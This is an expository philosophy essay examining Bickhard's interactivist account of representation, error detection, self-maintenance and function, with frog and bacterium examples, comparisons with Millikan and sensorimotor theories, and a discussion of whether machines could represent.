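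Besides the causes of the indication, there is a chain of effects. After a successful flick, the fly touches the tongue, the tongue's receptors respond, and signals travel to the brain. The set O contains only the internal states at the end of this chain. If an experimenter stimulated the right nerves just after each flick, the interaction would end in O even though the frog had caught nothing, and the indication would be true by the definition above.

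So the content O provides is only that a flick here would end in certain internal states. Bickhard's phrase "tongue flicking and eating" goes further, because including eating requires a standard of success beyond reaching the indicated state. His view that these interactions help keep the frog alive gives him such a standard, but that standard doesn't follow from the comparison with axioms.

An interactivist can make the content more specific by combining indications. Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu compares this to adding axioms, which narrows the class of models. Suppose the frog also indicates that nudging the thing in front of it, N, would lead to the internal states P that normally follow when something flies away. Both indications are true only in environments that belong to both classes:

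Environments(Q, O) ∩ Environments(N, P)

Dangling meat doesn't qualify, because it doesn't fly away. Moths still qualify, though more indications could exclude them. Each added indication can narrow the class, but no finite number guarantees that only flies remain, because a mechanical fly that behaved correctly in every indicated interaction would still qualify.

The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks a frog represents flies as flies, but Bickhard does not think so. It is more serious when applied to human thought, because people can wonder whether the thing in front of them is a real fly or a mechanical one. To explain this, Bickhard has to show that large webs of indications can represent that difference even though a frog's few indications cannot.

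### Whether implicit definition needs a language

A logician might object that the comparison with Hilbert fails earlier than this. The axioms about villages pick out their models only because "every", "not" and "exactly one" already have meanings and there are rules for deciding whether a sentence is true of a given arrangement. A frog has no sentences and no such rules, and without an interpreted language, the objection goes, an environment has nothing to satisfy.

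Kuyumcuoğlu Tütüncüoğlu discusses a similar complaint that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars considered in the 1950s. The complaint is that implicit definition only relates words to other words, so it can't produce meaning outside language. Sellars replied that explicit definition also only passes meaning from some words to others. The reply seems correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint in the frog's case, because the frog has no words.

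A better reply is that physical processes can serve the function that rules of interpretation serve in logic. A key opens some locks and not others, and which ones it opens doesn't depend on language. Likewise, a tongue flick in a given environment either would or would not end in one of the indicated states. An observer may choose how to divide the frog's surroundings into e1, e2 and e3, but that choice doesn't affect whether a flick would succeed where the frog is sitting.

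The frog also doesn't have to choose what its indication applies to, because an indication always applies to the frog's environment at the time the frog sets it up. A set of axioms, by contrast, is not true or false until someone picks an arrangement to apply it to, which was part of what bothered Frege.

These replies show that an indication can pick out a class of environments without a language. But a key also picks out a class of locks, and a key represents nothing. Unlike the frog, it doesn't anticipate any outcome, so no outcome could be an error for it. The comparison with Hilbert explains which environments would make an anticipation true, but Bickhard has to explain separately why the frog anticipates anything at all.

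## How an anticipation is true, false or found to be false

A frog has a fly on its left and another on its right, and the one on the right is behind a clean pane of glass. The frog has an indication that it can eat by flicking its tongue in either direction. It flicks to the left and eats. The indication for the right is false, because a flick that way would have hit the glass, but the frog never finds out.

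Bickhard says in *Interactive Knowing* that an indication is true or false even if the animal never acts on it. An indication concerns how an interaction would go, which depends on what the animal and its surroundings are like. On this view, truth is different from success, because success is an event that doesn't have to happen for an indication to be true.

An indication can be false without being what Bickhard calls "falsified for the organism itself". It is false in environment e if r(I, e), the internal state in which the interaction would leave the system, lies outside the indicated set O. To detect the error, the system has to carry out the interaction, and something in it has to react when the interaction does not end in O. In *Interactivism* he writes as though acting were enough to detect error. *Interactive Knowing* is more careful, and says that error is detectable only potentially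 and fallibly, and only by sufficiently complex creatures. *Interaction and Representation* suggests how to reconcile the two. Whether the system has entered the indicated state is a fact inside the system, and Bickhard says that this fact is available to influence what happens next, but a simple animal may have nothing that uses it.

| Situation | Does the frog flick? | Indication | Does the frog find out? |
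|---|---|---|---|
| Fly within reach | yes | true | the flick goes as indicated |
| Fly within reach | no | true | no |
| Fly behind glass | no | false | no |
| Fly behind glass, frog reacts to a miss | yes | false | yes, so it is falsified |
| Fly behind glass, frog has no reaction to a miss | yes | false | no, although the evidence is inside it |

### Five requirements on a theory

In *The Interactivist Model*, Bickhard uses detectable error as the starting point for a list of requirements. Animals learn from their mistakes. If an animal could never detect an error in its own representations, it could not learn from one, so a theory that rules out such detection must be wrong. The rest of the list comes from asking what detection takes. The animal needs access to the content of its representation and to whatever it compares that content with. If the content came from another representation,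 we could ask where that one got its content, and so on without end. At some point there must be representations that have their content by their own nature, and whatever brings one of these into existence brings new content with it. This gives five requirements:

1. The system can sometimes detect its own errors.
2. The content is functionally accessible to the system, meaning that it can affect what the system does.
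3. The system can compare the content with what it represents.
4. The content is internally related to the representation.
5. Representation can emerge from things that are not representations.

An internal relation is one that a thing needs in order to be what it is. An arc of a circle could not be that arc without its relation to the circle's center. A glass's relation to the table it sits on is external, because it is still the same glass after someone lifts it off. The relation between three dots and the letter S in Morse code is also external, because the dots stand for S only for people who already know the code.

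According to Bickhard, interactivism meets all five. The frog can detect an error when its flick leaves the range it is prepared for. Its preparedness and the actual course of the flick are both inside it, so it has access to both and can compare them. The content is internally related because the interaction and the set O fix which environments would make the indication true, without anyone assigning them. An indication has a truth value even though the pointers and switches it is made of are not representations.

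A very simple system can make the comparison. In his 1993 paper, Bickhard describes a subsystem with two parts, a switch and an activity. The environment influences the switch. Under some internal conditions the switch starts the activity, and under others it passes control to another part of the system. If the activity doesn't produce the conditions for passing control on, the switch starts it again. The switch thus registers the failure, although the system contains no description of its goal.

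The second and third requirements are harder to meet than this suggests. The content of the frog's indication is that conditions around it would support a flick, and the frog has no access to those conditions. It has access only to O and to the state it ends up in. What connects these to the content is the definition from the last section:

if r(I, e) ∉ O, then e ∉ Environments(I, O).

So if the flick ends outside O, the content was false.

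This link matters for the comparison with Millikan's theory, in which a frog cannot consult the ancestral history that fixes the content of its representations. Millikan could reply that it doesn't need to, because a frog that spits out anything bitter responds to many of its errors, whatever made them errors. Bickhard's frog doesn't inspect its presuppositions either, so if accessibility means being able to inspect what makes a representation true, both theories fail the requirement. Interactivism still has an advantage, though a smaller one than Bickhard claims, because ending outside O guarantees that the indication was false, while a bitter taste is only evidence that the thing was not a fly.

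### The sceptic's demand

Bickhard thinks that system-detectable error also answers an old sceptical argument that nobody can detect their own errors. According to the argument, you would have to compare a representation with the world to check it. But you know the world only through your representations, so you would have to step outside yourself to make the comparison, which nobody can do. Bickhard complains that most people ignore this argument as unsolvable, even though learning would be impossible if its conclusion were true. On his account, the mistake is to assume that detecting an error requires a view of both the representation and the world. The frog can detect an error without one because it compares an internal course with an internal expectation.

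This is a good answer to the claim that a creature could never correct itself, but it does little to answer a sceptic who doubts there is an outside world. A dreamer can push a door, expecting it to open, and find that it sticks. The expectation fails much as it would if the dreamer were awake, but there is no door. An internal mismatch shows that things did not go as expected, but it takes a further argument to show that something outside caused it.

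*Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in the journal *Mind & Language*, rejects the condition that a system must be able to detect errors in its use of a representation for it to be a representation. The paper argues that this condition is unmotivated and too strong, since theories committed to it cannot accommodate representations that researchers have proposed to explain visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. If the visual system represents the lines as unequal, it seems unable to correct itself.

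An interactivist can answer that the system in question is the whole person, who can detect the error with a ruler. The argument from learning shows only that a theory must allow for detectable error somewhere. *Interaction and Representation* makes the stronger claim that something can be representational for a system only if it can be in error for that system. The illusion is a problem for this claim, which the argument from learning doesn't establish.

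### Two standards of success

So far, an interaction has counted as successful if it went as indicated. Bickhard also uses a second standard in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, where he says that an indication presupposes that an interaction is appropriate, and derives appropriateness from contributing to the system's continued existence. *The Interactivist Model* uses both standards within a few paragraphs, calling activities true to the system's nature when they help to maintain the system and false when they do not proceed as anticipated.

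Success can mean that an interaction stays within the anticipated course or that it helps the organism survive. The two standards usually agree, since a tongue flick that ends as indicated also feeds the frog. They disagree for the bacterium in the gradient of fake sugar, say saccharin (whether it would fool real bacteria doesn't matter here). Suppose the bacterium indicates that its receptor signal will keep rising if it swims on, which credits it with more than Bickhard's description allows. In saccharin the signal does keep rising, but the bacterium starves, so its indication is true by the first standard and false by the second.

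The reverse can happen too. A current might sweep the bacterium out of a real sugar gradient, so that its signal falls, and away from a poison it could not detect. The bacterium would not be prepared for this outcome of swimming there, but would survive because of it.

Bickhard wants error that the organism can detect, and he gets it only if the truth of an anticipation depends on whether the interaction goes as anticipated. The bacterium can register whether its signal is rising, but it has no direct way to register whether swimming is keeping it alive. If truth depends on survival, the indication it makes in saccharin is false in a way it cannot discover, which is Bickhard's objection to Millikan's account of the frog.

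He could add a sensor for the bacterium's internal energy, and an indication that continuing to swim will raise the energy level within ten minutes. The saccharin would then falsify that indication, but it would do so because an internal course had departed from the indicated one, so the course standard would still determine whether the indication was false. A slow poison that provided energy for the first ten minutes would not falsify it.

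It seems best to use the anticipated course to decide whether a given indication is true. Survival is then meant to explain why ending outside O is an error and not just a different outcome, and Bickhard argues separately that it can. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Cummins that shows why some explanation is needed. A groove in a card steers a toy car through a maze. The card is right if the aim is to get through, and wrong if the aim is to hit a particular wall. The car has no aim of its own, so an observer has to supply one.

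Bickhard doesn't separate the two jobs in this way, and in some sentences he plainly makes truth depend on survival. This causes problems in several of the cases below.

### Success without truth

A common objection to pragmatist theories is that false beliefs can work. For centuries, sailors have navigated by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the earth. An interactivist can answer that a successful voyage confirms only the indications the sailor relied on, such as that this heading would lead to that harbor. The belief that the heavens really circle the earth supports other indications that fail, including some about what an astronomer would see through a telescope pointed at Venus.

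Cases of luck are harder to judge. Suppose the frog flicks at the fly behind the glass and catches a moth that happens to cross in front of the pane. The flick ends in O, so the indication was true, although the frog seems to have been lucky rather than right. Interactivists reply that the indication was only that some set of conditions sufficient for a flick to end in O held, not that the fly was within reach. One such set did hold, but the luck shows that the frog's way of setting up indications is unreliable. Similarly, someone who reads a stopped clock may happen to have a true belief about the time, but we wouldn't say that they know it.

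This reply works only if truth depends on the anticipated course. Suppose the frog flicks its tongue at a fly and misses, but the lunge carries it out of reach of a snake it had not noticed. Flicking helped keep the frog alive, so the indication would be true by the survival standard, which can't be right. *The Interactivist Model* concedes in a footnote that accidental contributions are a challenge for Bickhard's account of function, and leaves the answer to another work.

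### Failure without an obvious mistake

A fly is moving within a frog's reach, with nothing in the way. A falling pine cone knocks the frog sideways just as it flicks its tongue. Most people would say the frog was right about the fly but unlucky.

On a strict interactivist view, the indication was false, because its content has no fixed limit and so covers pine cones as well as panes of glass. This verdict fits how we judge ordinary claims. If I say I can catch the 5:15 train and a burst pipe then floods the road, I was wrong, even though nobody would blame me.

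*The Dynamic Emergence of Representation* gives a looser answer, in which Bickhard describes dynamic presuppositions as conditions that make an interaction *likely* to contribute to the system's existence. A flick at an unobstructed fly is likely to succeed, so the pine cone wouldn't make the indication false. But then an interaction can fail while all its presuppositions hold, so failure is only evidence that the content was false, as the bitter taste was for Millikan's frog. Bickhard needs the strict reading to keep his advantage over Millikan, but that reading counts some bad luck as error.

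A disturbance can also come from inside the frog. If its tongue cramps, the flick fails even though the conditions outside were right. In the same text, presuppositions can concern conditions inside the system as well as outside it, so the failure shows that something the flick depended on was missing, but not that the frog was wrong about its environment.

### A pellet that goes down well

Suppose a frog swallows a pellet, and everything in its tongue, jaw and throat goes as it would with a fly. The indication was true if judged by the anticipated course. In Bickhard's view, the frog represents an opportunity for flicking and eating, not a fly. That makes this result easy to accept if the pellet is nourishing, since there is then no error by either standard.

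If the pellet is made of rubber, the two standards disagree again. An interactivist who judges an indication by whether the interaction goes as anticipated must call the frog's indication about the flick true. The frog may also have indicated that swallowing would be followed by less hunger, and that indication was false. It could in principle discover this a few hours later, though it might then have trouble connecting its hunger with the pellet. A frog that indicated nothing beyond the swallow would have made no mistake.

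So how much the frog can be wrong about depends on how far ahead it anticipates. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner argues that theories that derive content from an animal's evolutionary or learning history face a persistent tension between assigning determinate contents and allowing for misrepresentation. He proposes grounding content in the agent's own abilities instead. The rubber pellet suggests that looking forward does not remove this tension by itself. If an account includes only what the frog anticipates up to the swallow, it gives the frog a fairly definite content, but then the frog makes no error when it swallows the pellet.

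One of Bickhard's own examples adds to the difficulty. A poison molecule that mimics a neurotransmitter docks on a cell's receptor and sets off activity in the cell. The poison depends on the neurotransmitter in the way Fodor thinks mistakes depend on correct uses, but Bickhard says the error is only functional, since the cell represents nothing.

That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with counting the bacterium's swimming in saccharin as a misrepresentation. In both the cell and the bacterium, a molecule triggers a response that does not suit the actual conditions. Bickhard could say that the bacterium acts on its surroundings and the cell merely reacts. A clearer answer is that representational error requires an indicated outcome, which the cell lacks, but an ordinary bacterium lacks one too, because its swimming is just triggered.

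### Finding out what went wrong

When an interaction fails, the failure doesn't identify its cause. Bickhard says only that at least one presupposition was false. Since different sets of conditions could each have been enough for success, we can be a little more exact. Call these sets K₁, K₂ and so on. Then:

I succeeds ⇔ every condition in K₁ holds, or every condition in K₂ holds, or ...

A failure implies that at least one condition in each set was false, but it doesn't show which. A frog that flicks its tongue at a fly and misses may have hit a pane of glass, misjudged the distance or had a cramp. Scientists face the same problem when a prediction fails, because the fault may lie in the theory, the instruments or some background assumption.

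Interactivists reply that a system can use an error without diagnosing it. It can try another interaction, or change how it sets up indications and keep whatever works better. This is slow, but it fits Bickhard's view that learners have to try things out.

A system with many linked indications can do better. Suppose a lamp does not come on when someone presses the switch. The bulb may have failed, a fuse for that room may have blown, or the whole house may have lost power. If a radio in the same room works, the bulb is probably to blame. If the radio is dead but the kitchen light works, it is probably the fuse. Each test involves another indication that could fail, and the pattern of successes and failures narrows down the cause. (A language-model agent whose tests report an error has a similar problem.)

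*Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* gives a larger role to this sort of cross-checking. It defends the view that systems detect errors by checking whether their representations cohere, and argues that a representation's truth or falsity can then causally affect what the system does. But a system can't tell from a conflict between two representations which of them is wrong, and false representations can agree with each other. For example, the person with the lamp could still be mistaken if the radio runs on batteries.

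A frog with only a few indications can't run tests like these. It can try again from another spot, but it will miss again if the glass is still in the way.

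## Why Bickhard ties representation to self-maintenance

When a frog flicks its tongue at a fly behind glass, the flick ends in a state outside O, the set of outcomes the frog was prepared for. To call this an error and not just a different outcome, Bickhard needs a standard that belongs to the frog. He finds one in the frog's need to keep doing certain things to stay alive.

In outline, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

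1. Being false is a way of going wrong, so truth is a norm, meaning a standard that something can meet or fail to meet.
2. If a representation belongs to a system, its norm must belong to that system too.
3. A system has norms of its own when its parts and activities have functions, because anything with a function can fail to perform it.
4. Functions of this kind arise where a process far from thermodynamic equilibrium depends on contributions to its own persistence.
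5. So representation arises in processes of this kind.

In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, Bickhard uses cars and word processors to explain why the norm must belong to the system. A car has the function of carrying passengers only because people make and use cars for that purpose. A theory meant to explain minds can't rely on norms that come from the minds of drivers and programmers.

The argument so far shows only that representation can arise in self-maintaining processes. To exclude everything else, including most machines, Bickhard needs functions of the right kind to arise *only* in such processes, which is why he spends so much effort on a rival account of function.

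### Rocks, flames and bacteria

A physical system is in thermodynamic equilibrium when it has settled as far as it can, like coffee that has cooled to room temperature. Some things last well in that condition. An atom stays as it is unless something hits it with enough energy, much as a marble stays at the bottom of a bowl unless something pushes it hard enough. Bickhard calls this energy-well stability. An atom can last for billions of years, even when sealed off from its surroundings.

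A candle flame is far from equilibrium and lasts only as long as something keeps it there, so it goes out if it is sealed off. Outside sources maintain some processes of this kind entirely, as when pumps feed a steady flow of chemicals into a vat. A candle flame partly maintains itself. Its heat melts wax, which rises up the wick, then vaporizes that wax and keeps the wick hot enough for the vapor to burn. The hot air also rises, which carries off waste gases and draws in fresh oxygen. Bickhard calls such a process self-maintenant.

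The flame has only one way to keep going, so it goes out when the wax runs out. Bickhard's bacterium can switch between two, swimming and tumbling, as conditions change. This makes it recursively self-maintenant, meaning that it maintains its own ability to maintain itself. It needs mechanisms for detecting its direction and for switching, which Bickhard calls infrastructure. These have to stay much the same while the bacterium alternates between swimming and tumbling.

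Bickhard defines function in terms of these processes. Something serves a function for a system if it contributes to that system's persistence. Functions are therefore relative to a system. A parasite's heart, for example, serves a function for the parasite but harms the host. A failed kidney no longer serves the function of filtering blood, but it still has that function. Bickhard explains this by saying that the rest of the body depends on something in the kidney's position filtering the blood.

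### Whether persistence can supply a norm

Many philosophers would object that no fact about flames or kidneys can produce a norm. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, is usually read as supporting them with the following argument. If the premises of an argument contain only factual terms, any other term in the conclusion must come in through a definition. We can then replace that term with its definition, and keep doing so until the conclusion contains only factual terms too.

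Bickhard replies that this works only for explicit definitions, and that implicit ones such as Hilbert's supply no phrase to substitute for a term. He is right about definitions, but his reply only removes an objection to the idea that norms can come from facts. It gives no example of a norm that does, because Hilbert's axioms don't contain any norms.

Bickhard also answers the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who argued that if the basic particles of physics cause everything that happens, higher levels of organization have nothing left to cause. Bickhard replies that modern physics has no particles at this basic level, only fields, which are organized processes. Denying causal power to organization would then mean denying it to everything. A defender of Kim could probably restate the argument in terms of small regions of a field. Even if Bickhard is right, he has shown only that organization has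 causal power, which isn't enough to establish a norm.

Why should contributing to persistence count as success? A candle flame also uses up its wax, which contributes to its going out, so we could describe the burning as serving either end. Bickhard says in a footnote that stability isn't itself normative, and that functions are normative only relative to it. This sounds a lot like Cummins's card, which is right or wrong only relative to an aim. The best answer I can construct for Bickhard is that a flame, unlike a rock, exists only while certain things keep happening, so persistence isn't an aim that an observer chose for it. If the flame goes out, there is no longer a system for which anything could go well.

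This is a reason to treat persistence as special, but not much reason to think that anything matters *to* the flame. Bickhard can't easily say that things matter only to creatures that feel, because he wants norms to apply to bacteria too. In an otherwise enthusiastic review, Lundh complains that Bickhard says little about sentience in *The Whole Person* and treats the felt qualities of experience as products of reflection.

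### A lion that assembles by chance

The main rival account, which Millikan defends, bases functions on the history of natural selection. Kidneys have the function of filtering blood because ancestral kidneys helped their owners survive and reproduce by filtering blood, which is why kidneys exist now. The account easily explains why a kidney that stops working still has this function, since its ancestry hasn't changed.

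Suppose that by chance some molecules form a lion exactly like one in the zoo. Its heart pumps blood and its kidneys filter it. But the lion has no ancestors, so on the selection account none of its organs has a function. Defenders of the account usually accept this consequence. Bickhard points out that a similar case must occur in real evolution. The first time an organ does something useful, it has not yet been selected for that, so on this account it doesn't yet have that function.

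Bickhard thinks the lions reveal a deeper problem, which is that functions based on selection have no effect on what happens next. The lions are physically identical and will behave in the same way, even though only one has organs with functions. The past can affect the future only through the present, and the present is the same in both cases.

A defender of Millikan can reply that plenty of real properties depend on history in this way. A perfect forgery of a coin differs from a genuine one only in where it came from, and both fall at the same speed. A thing's history also still explains why it exists. I think this reply is good enough for kidneys, but it is less convincing for representation, which is supposed to help explain what an animal does now. The two lions would stalk the same zebra in the same way, and it would be odd to explain only one of the hunts by what the lion represents.

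Bickhard's own account mostly avoids the objection. Two frogs can be in identical internal states while one faces a fly within reach and the other faces a fly behind glass, so truth also depends on something outside the frog. But in this case, that external difference affects what happens if the frogs flick their tongues.

Bickhard's charge that the selection account is circular seems weaker. He argues that selection can favor an organ only if the organ is already useful, and that usefulness is normative. Millikan could answer that "useful" here means only that the organ caused its owners to leave more offspring, which is a plain causal fact. Bickhard could keep the charge by insisting that such facts are normative, but if he grants that they aren't, it is hard to see why contributing to a flame's persistence is normative either. In an endnote to his 1993 paper, he asks defenders of selection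 why contributions to the existence of current systems should be the criterion for function. That is a fair question, but it applies to his own account with little change.

### Two conditions

In *Function, Anticipation, Representation*, Bickhard writes that he could develop his model of representation on a selection-based account of function, although he would do it differently from that account's defenders. He rejects the account because he thinks it fails to explain how functions arise in nature, not because it would conflict with his view of anticipation.

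Bickhard's theory has two separable conditions. The anticipation condition requires a system to form expectations about its own interactions and to be able to detect when they are violated. The self-maintenance condition requires those interactions to help keep the system in existence. Someone could accept the anticipation condition but derive the norm from selection or another source.

| System | Anticipation condition | Self-maintenance condition |
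|---|---|---|
| Rock | no | no |
| Candle flame | no | yes |
| Bacterium with triggered swimming | no | yes |
| Furnace controller that waits for a flame signal | yes | no |
| Frog that reacts to a miss | yes | yes |

(The furnace controller may save itself from an explosion by closing the gas valve. But it would also last for years in a box, so it doesn't depend on doing this in the way that a frog depends on eating.)

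Self-maintenance isn't enough for representation. The candle flame has no expectations about its wax, and nothing in it could be false.

It is harder to say whether anticipation is enough for representation. The controller's indication is true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of it, because the wiring determines which outcomes would make it true. If a technician rewired the controller to indicate that no flame signal would follow the spark, a dead gas supply would make its indication true instead of false. But the controller has no reason for the truth of its indication to matter to it, and Bickhard's argument requires such a reason to be part of what representation is. Someone who thinks truth is simply a matter of whether things are as represented, and not a norm, can accept anticipation as sufficient.

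Survival also gives a less exact reason to value truth than the argument suggests. Indications that were always wrong couldn't help a frog choose among its options, but mostly false ones can still help it survive. Suppose that jumping into the pond uses 1 unit of energy, being caught by a hawk does harm equivalent to losing 100, and 5 in every 100 shadows belong to hawks. Over 100 shadows, jumping every time uses 100 units, while staying put loses the equivalent of 500. A frog that jumps because it indicates that staying would end in a painful grab is therefore better off, even though its indication is false 95 percent of the time. Bickhard could answer that the frog indicates only that a grab is possible. The indication would then not be false when no hawk comes, but the frog would also find it hard to discover an error.

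### Accidents, sacrifices and toys

A doctor listening to a patient's heart hears an odd beat and catches a disease in time. The noise has helped the patient survive, so by Bickhard's definition it has served a function, although nobody thinks hearts are for making noise. Bickhard could partly answer this objection by saying that the heart doesn't *have* the function of making noise, because the rest of the body doesn't depend on the noise. In the endnotes of his 1993 paper, Bickhard also treats functions as a matter of what types of organization tend to do, which would let him ignore a single lucky case. But he would still have to say which type counts, because heart noises probably do tend to prolong life among patients whose doctors have stethoscopes.

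Other cases are a problem if the self-maintenance condition applies to each interaction separately. A child who turns over a toy block expects to see another face of it, but her survival doesn't depend on this. A cook who knows that touching a hot pan would hurt correctly represents the outcome of an interaction that would harm him, and he avoids touching the pan for that reason.

Self-sacrifice is a sharper version of the problem. Bickhard borrows Donald Campbell's example of soldier termites whose jaws are so large that they can't feed themselves. Other termites feed the soldiers, and the soldiers defend the colony. Bickhard uses the example to show that the organization of a colony can explain facts about the molecules in a termite's jaw, but it also raises a question about function. Suppose a soldier indicates that biting an invading ant will end in a certain feeling of resistance, bites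 it, feels the resistance, and dies in the fight. The anticipation was true, but the interaction didn't help keep the termite alive.

It did help the colony, but if the norm comes from the colony, the termite's representation is judged by a standard that isn't the termite's own, which Bickhard's second premise doesn't allow. In 1993 he defined function more broadly, to include making new instances of the same pattern more likely. This would cover a parent that dies protecting its young. But it brings his view closer to the selection account, and *The Interactivist Model* explains function in terms of contributions to the system's own stability.

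A better solution is to apply the condition to the whole system. A child, a cook and a termite all keep themselves going by interacting with their surroundings, even if some of their interactions don't help and a few are fatal. We should probably read the condition even more loosely. A paralyzed patient with a feeding tube and a ventilator may be able to move only her eyes, which she uses to pick out letters on a screen. The processes in her cells keep her alive and her eye movements don't, at least not directly, but she obviously still represents the letters.

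This loose reading handles the cases, but it reduces the role of self-maintenance to determining which systems can have representations. Self-maintenance no longer helps determine what any particular anticipation is about or whether it is true.

### A bacterium with an energy budget

Spencer, Roesch and colleagues (2013), in *Emergent representations from distributed interactive dynamics*, tried to build some of this into a computer simulation. Their simulated bacterium lives in a sugar gradient and can swim or tumble. A population of small subprograms, which they call agents, controls which it does. Each agent randomly pairs a target input with an action, which amounts to a guess that the action would be beneficial in that situation.

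The agents compete to control the bacterium. An agent competes better if it has more energy and if the current input fits its target. Agents that don't compete tend to drift toward new guesses, and unused ones deactivate. When the bacterium takes in energy, the agents share it out by these rules:

Φₐ(t) = σₐ(t) · exp(−(t − τₐ(t)) / λ)

Bₐ(t) = E(x(t)) / μₐ(t)

dₐ(t) = 1 − Φₐ(t) + Φₐ(t) · Bₐ(t)

Δeₐ(t) = E(x(t)) · dₐ(t) / (sum of all agents' demands)

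Φ is the agent's causal effect on the bacterium's behavior. It starts at strength σ and fades after τ at a rate set by λ. E is the energy available at the bacterium's position x, and B compares E with a benchmark μ for that agent. The agent's demand, d, determines its share.

Suppose 12 units of energy come in and there are three agents. The first two each have a causal effect of 0.8, but the first has a benchmark of 8 and the second a benchmark of 24. The third has no effect on the action.

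| Agent | Φ | B | Demand | Energy received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Third | 0 | any | 1.0 | 4.0 |

An agent that influenced the action therefore gains if intake beats its benchmark and loses if it doesn't, while an agent that had no influence gets a neutral share. In the results, agents gather in clusters, some for swimming and some for tumbling. Spencer and colleagues describe these clusters as stable even though their members keep changing, and interpret the clusters as anticipations of beneficial interaction. They also call the model a caricature.

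The simulated bacterium has an advantage over the triggered one. In a gradient of fake sugar that yielded little energy, B would fall below 1 for the agents that produce the swimming, and they would lose influence. (Some real bacteria also seem to steer partly by the state of their own metabolism.) The model comes close to having a violated expectation, since it compares actual intake with a benchmark and changes as a result. But an agent can detect only that its action brought in less than the benchmark, and the rules don't prepare it for one course of swimming rather than another.

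It doesn't meet the self-maintenance condition, because the energy is a number in the computer's memory, and if it fell to zero the computer would carry on as before. Spencer and colleagues seem to accept this. They say that symbols might come to have meaning for a computer, but that on Bickhard's view this depends on whether the computer's body is far from equilibrium.

The model shows that anticipation and self-maintenance behave differently under simulation. Anticipation seems to be like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform. A program that sets up an expectation, compares it with what happens and changes course has done these things, whatever it runs on. Simulating a body that keeps itself in existence is more like simulating a storm, which doesn't get anyone wet.

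### What Bickhard says about machines

In 1993, Bickhard wrote that genuine representation could be built in machines, and that the control structures it needs are no more mysterious in a machine than in a nervous system. But he held that no passive system could have it, because a system that can't interact has no interactions to anticipate. He concluded that artificial intelligence, if it aims at systems that know things, must be a branch of robotics and not of computer science.

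In *Robots and Representations* (1998), Bickhard goes further and says that moderately complex robots already involve a form of representation that is for the robot itself, not just for its designer or user. The robots he describes meet the anticipation condition, but he doesn't say that they must maintain themselves.

By 2015 he was much more doubtful. In an interview in Faggella (2015), *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, he says that IBM's Watson computer can't think, because it doesn't interact and nothing it does can succeed or fail in the required sense. "I don't think computers could ever have normativity," he says. He adds that robots as we now conceive them aren't far from equilibrium, since their parts are like rocks and their batteries run down. But he doesn't rule out building robots that are far from equilibrium one day, and says such robots might have a stake in the world.

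These statements are hard to reconcile. Bickhard said at the time that the 1998 robots' errors were errors for the robot, so we can't explain the difference by saying that the robots had the right architecture and lacked only the norm. He also already had the idea of self-maintenance, since the 1993 paper bases function on it. He seems to have judged machines by the anticipation condition in the 1990s and by the self-maintenance condition later.

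The later verdict also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A laptop's casing is like a rock, but the pattern of activity in its working memory disappears within moments if the power fails. The laptop speeds up its fan or slows down its calculations when the processor gets too hot, and dims the screen when the battery is low. So it contains a process that can't survive in isolation and that switches between ways of keeping itself going. Bickhard could object that a bacterium builds and repairs its own infrastructure, whereas the laptop didn't make its own fan. That is a real difference, but a candle flame doesn't make its own wick either. He also describes self-maintenance as a matter of degree, which makes it awkward to use as a sharp line between frogs and machines.

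Being able to stop and start again doesn't show that a system has nothing at stake. Wood frogs in North America freeze in winter, their hearts stop, and in spring they thaw and recover. So another possible difference, that a robot with a flat battery will work again once someone recharges it while a starved frog is dead, doesn't show that the robot has nothing at stake.

In the interview, Bickhard also suggests that robots could begin to have a stake by maintaining what they have learned and what they have become through learning. But a robot's learned skills can be stored on a disk for years, where they are about as stable as a rock. Faggella doesn't report Bickhard explaining how his suggestion fits with the point about equilibrium.

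## Interactivism, sensorimotor contingencies and predictive processing

Bickhard's interactivism explains minds by what a creature expects to follow from its own actions, and sensorimotor contingency theory explains perception in a similar way. According to predictive processing, which is much better known than interactivism, the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. The three theories overlap considerably but differ on what an error is.

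### Knowing how sensations change

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, describe seeing as a way of exploring the surroundings in which the perceiver exercises mastery of sensorimotor contingencies. These are the rules for how sensory stimulation changes when the perceiver or the object moves.

They imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic after a sea monster has mixed up the cables, so the lights and dials no longer make sense. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can work out which signals come from the cameras and which from the robot arms. The brain is in a similar position, because nothing in a nerve signal itself marks it as visual. The signal counts as visual because it goes blank when the eyes close, shifts when they turn, and expands when the body moves forward, whereas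 signals from sounds don't change in these ways.

Other rules depend on the object. A coin looks elliptical when it tilts, and its far side comes into view when it turns over. After an operation, one patient who was born blind with cataracts was surprised that a round coin could change shape so much.

People know these rules in practice. Hardly anyone could describe how the look of a bulging surface should change as they walk past it, but people notice when the rules fail, as when new glasses make things seem to distort for a while whenever the wearer's head moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* defines this family of theories by the claim that perception requires an ability to predict the sensory consequences of one's own actions. Noë (2006), in *Precis of Action in perception*, goes further and says this sort of knowledge is part of what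 perceiving is.

Both this theory and interactivism reject what *Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Pak, 2025) calls the sandwich model, in which thinking comes between perception and action.

### A straight line and a red patch

O’Regan and Noë use straight lines to show how a rule could replace an inner picture. If the eye moves along a straight line, the line's image slides along itself, so the same receptors stay active (ignoring the ends of the line). Let L be the image on the retina and c(L) the pattern of nerve activity it produces. After the eye moves a distance t along the line, the image is L + t. Since L + t = L,

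c(L + t) = c(L).

This holds whatever c is. Even if somebody scrambled the optic nerve, moving along a straight line would still leave the pattern unchanged. The brain therefore doesn't need to correct for the eye's distortions before it can pick out straightness.

The image of a curve, by contrast, shifts to a different receptor when the eye moves sideways. Suppose the image lies x²/200 receptor widths above the horizontal at a distance of x widths from the center. If the eye moves 20 widths sideways, the image at the center rises by 400/200 = 2 widths, so the edge moves from the central receptor to one two places away.

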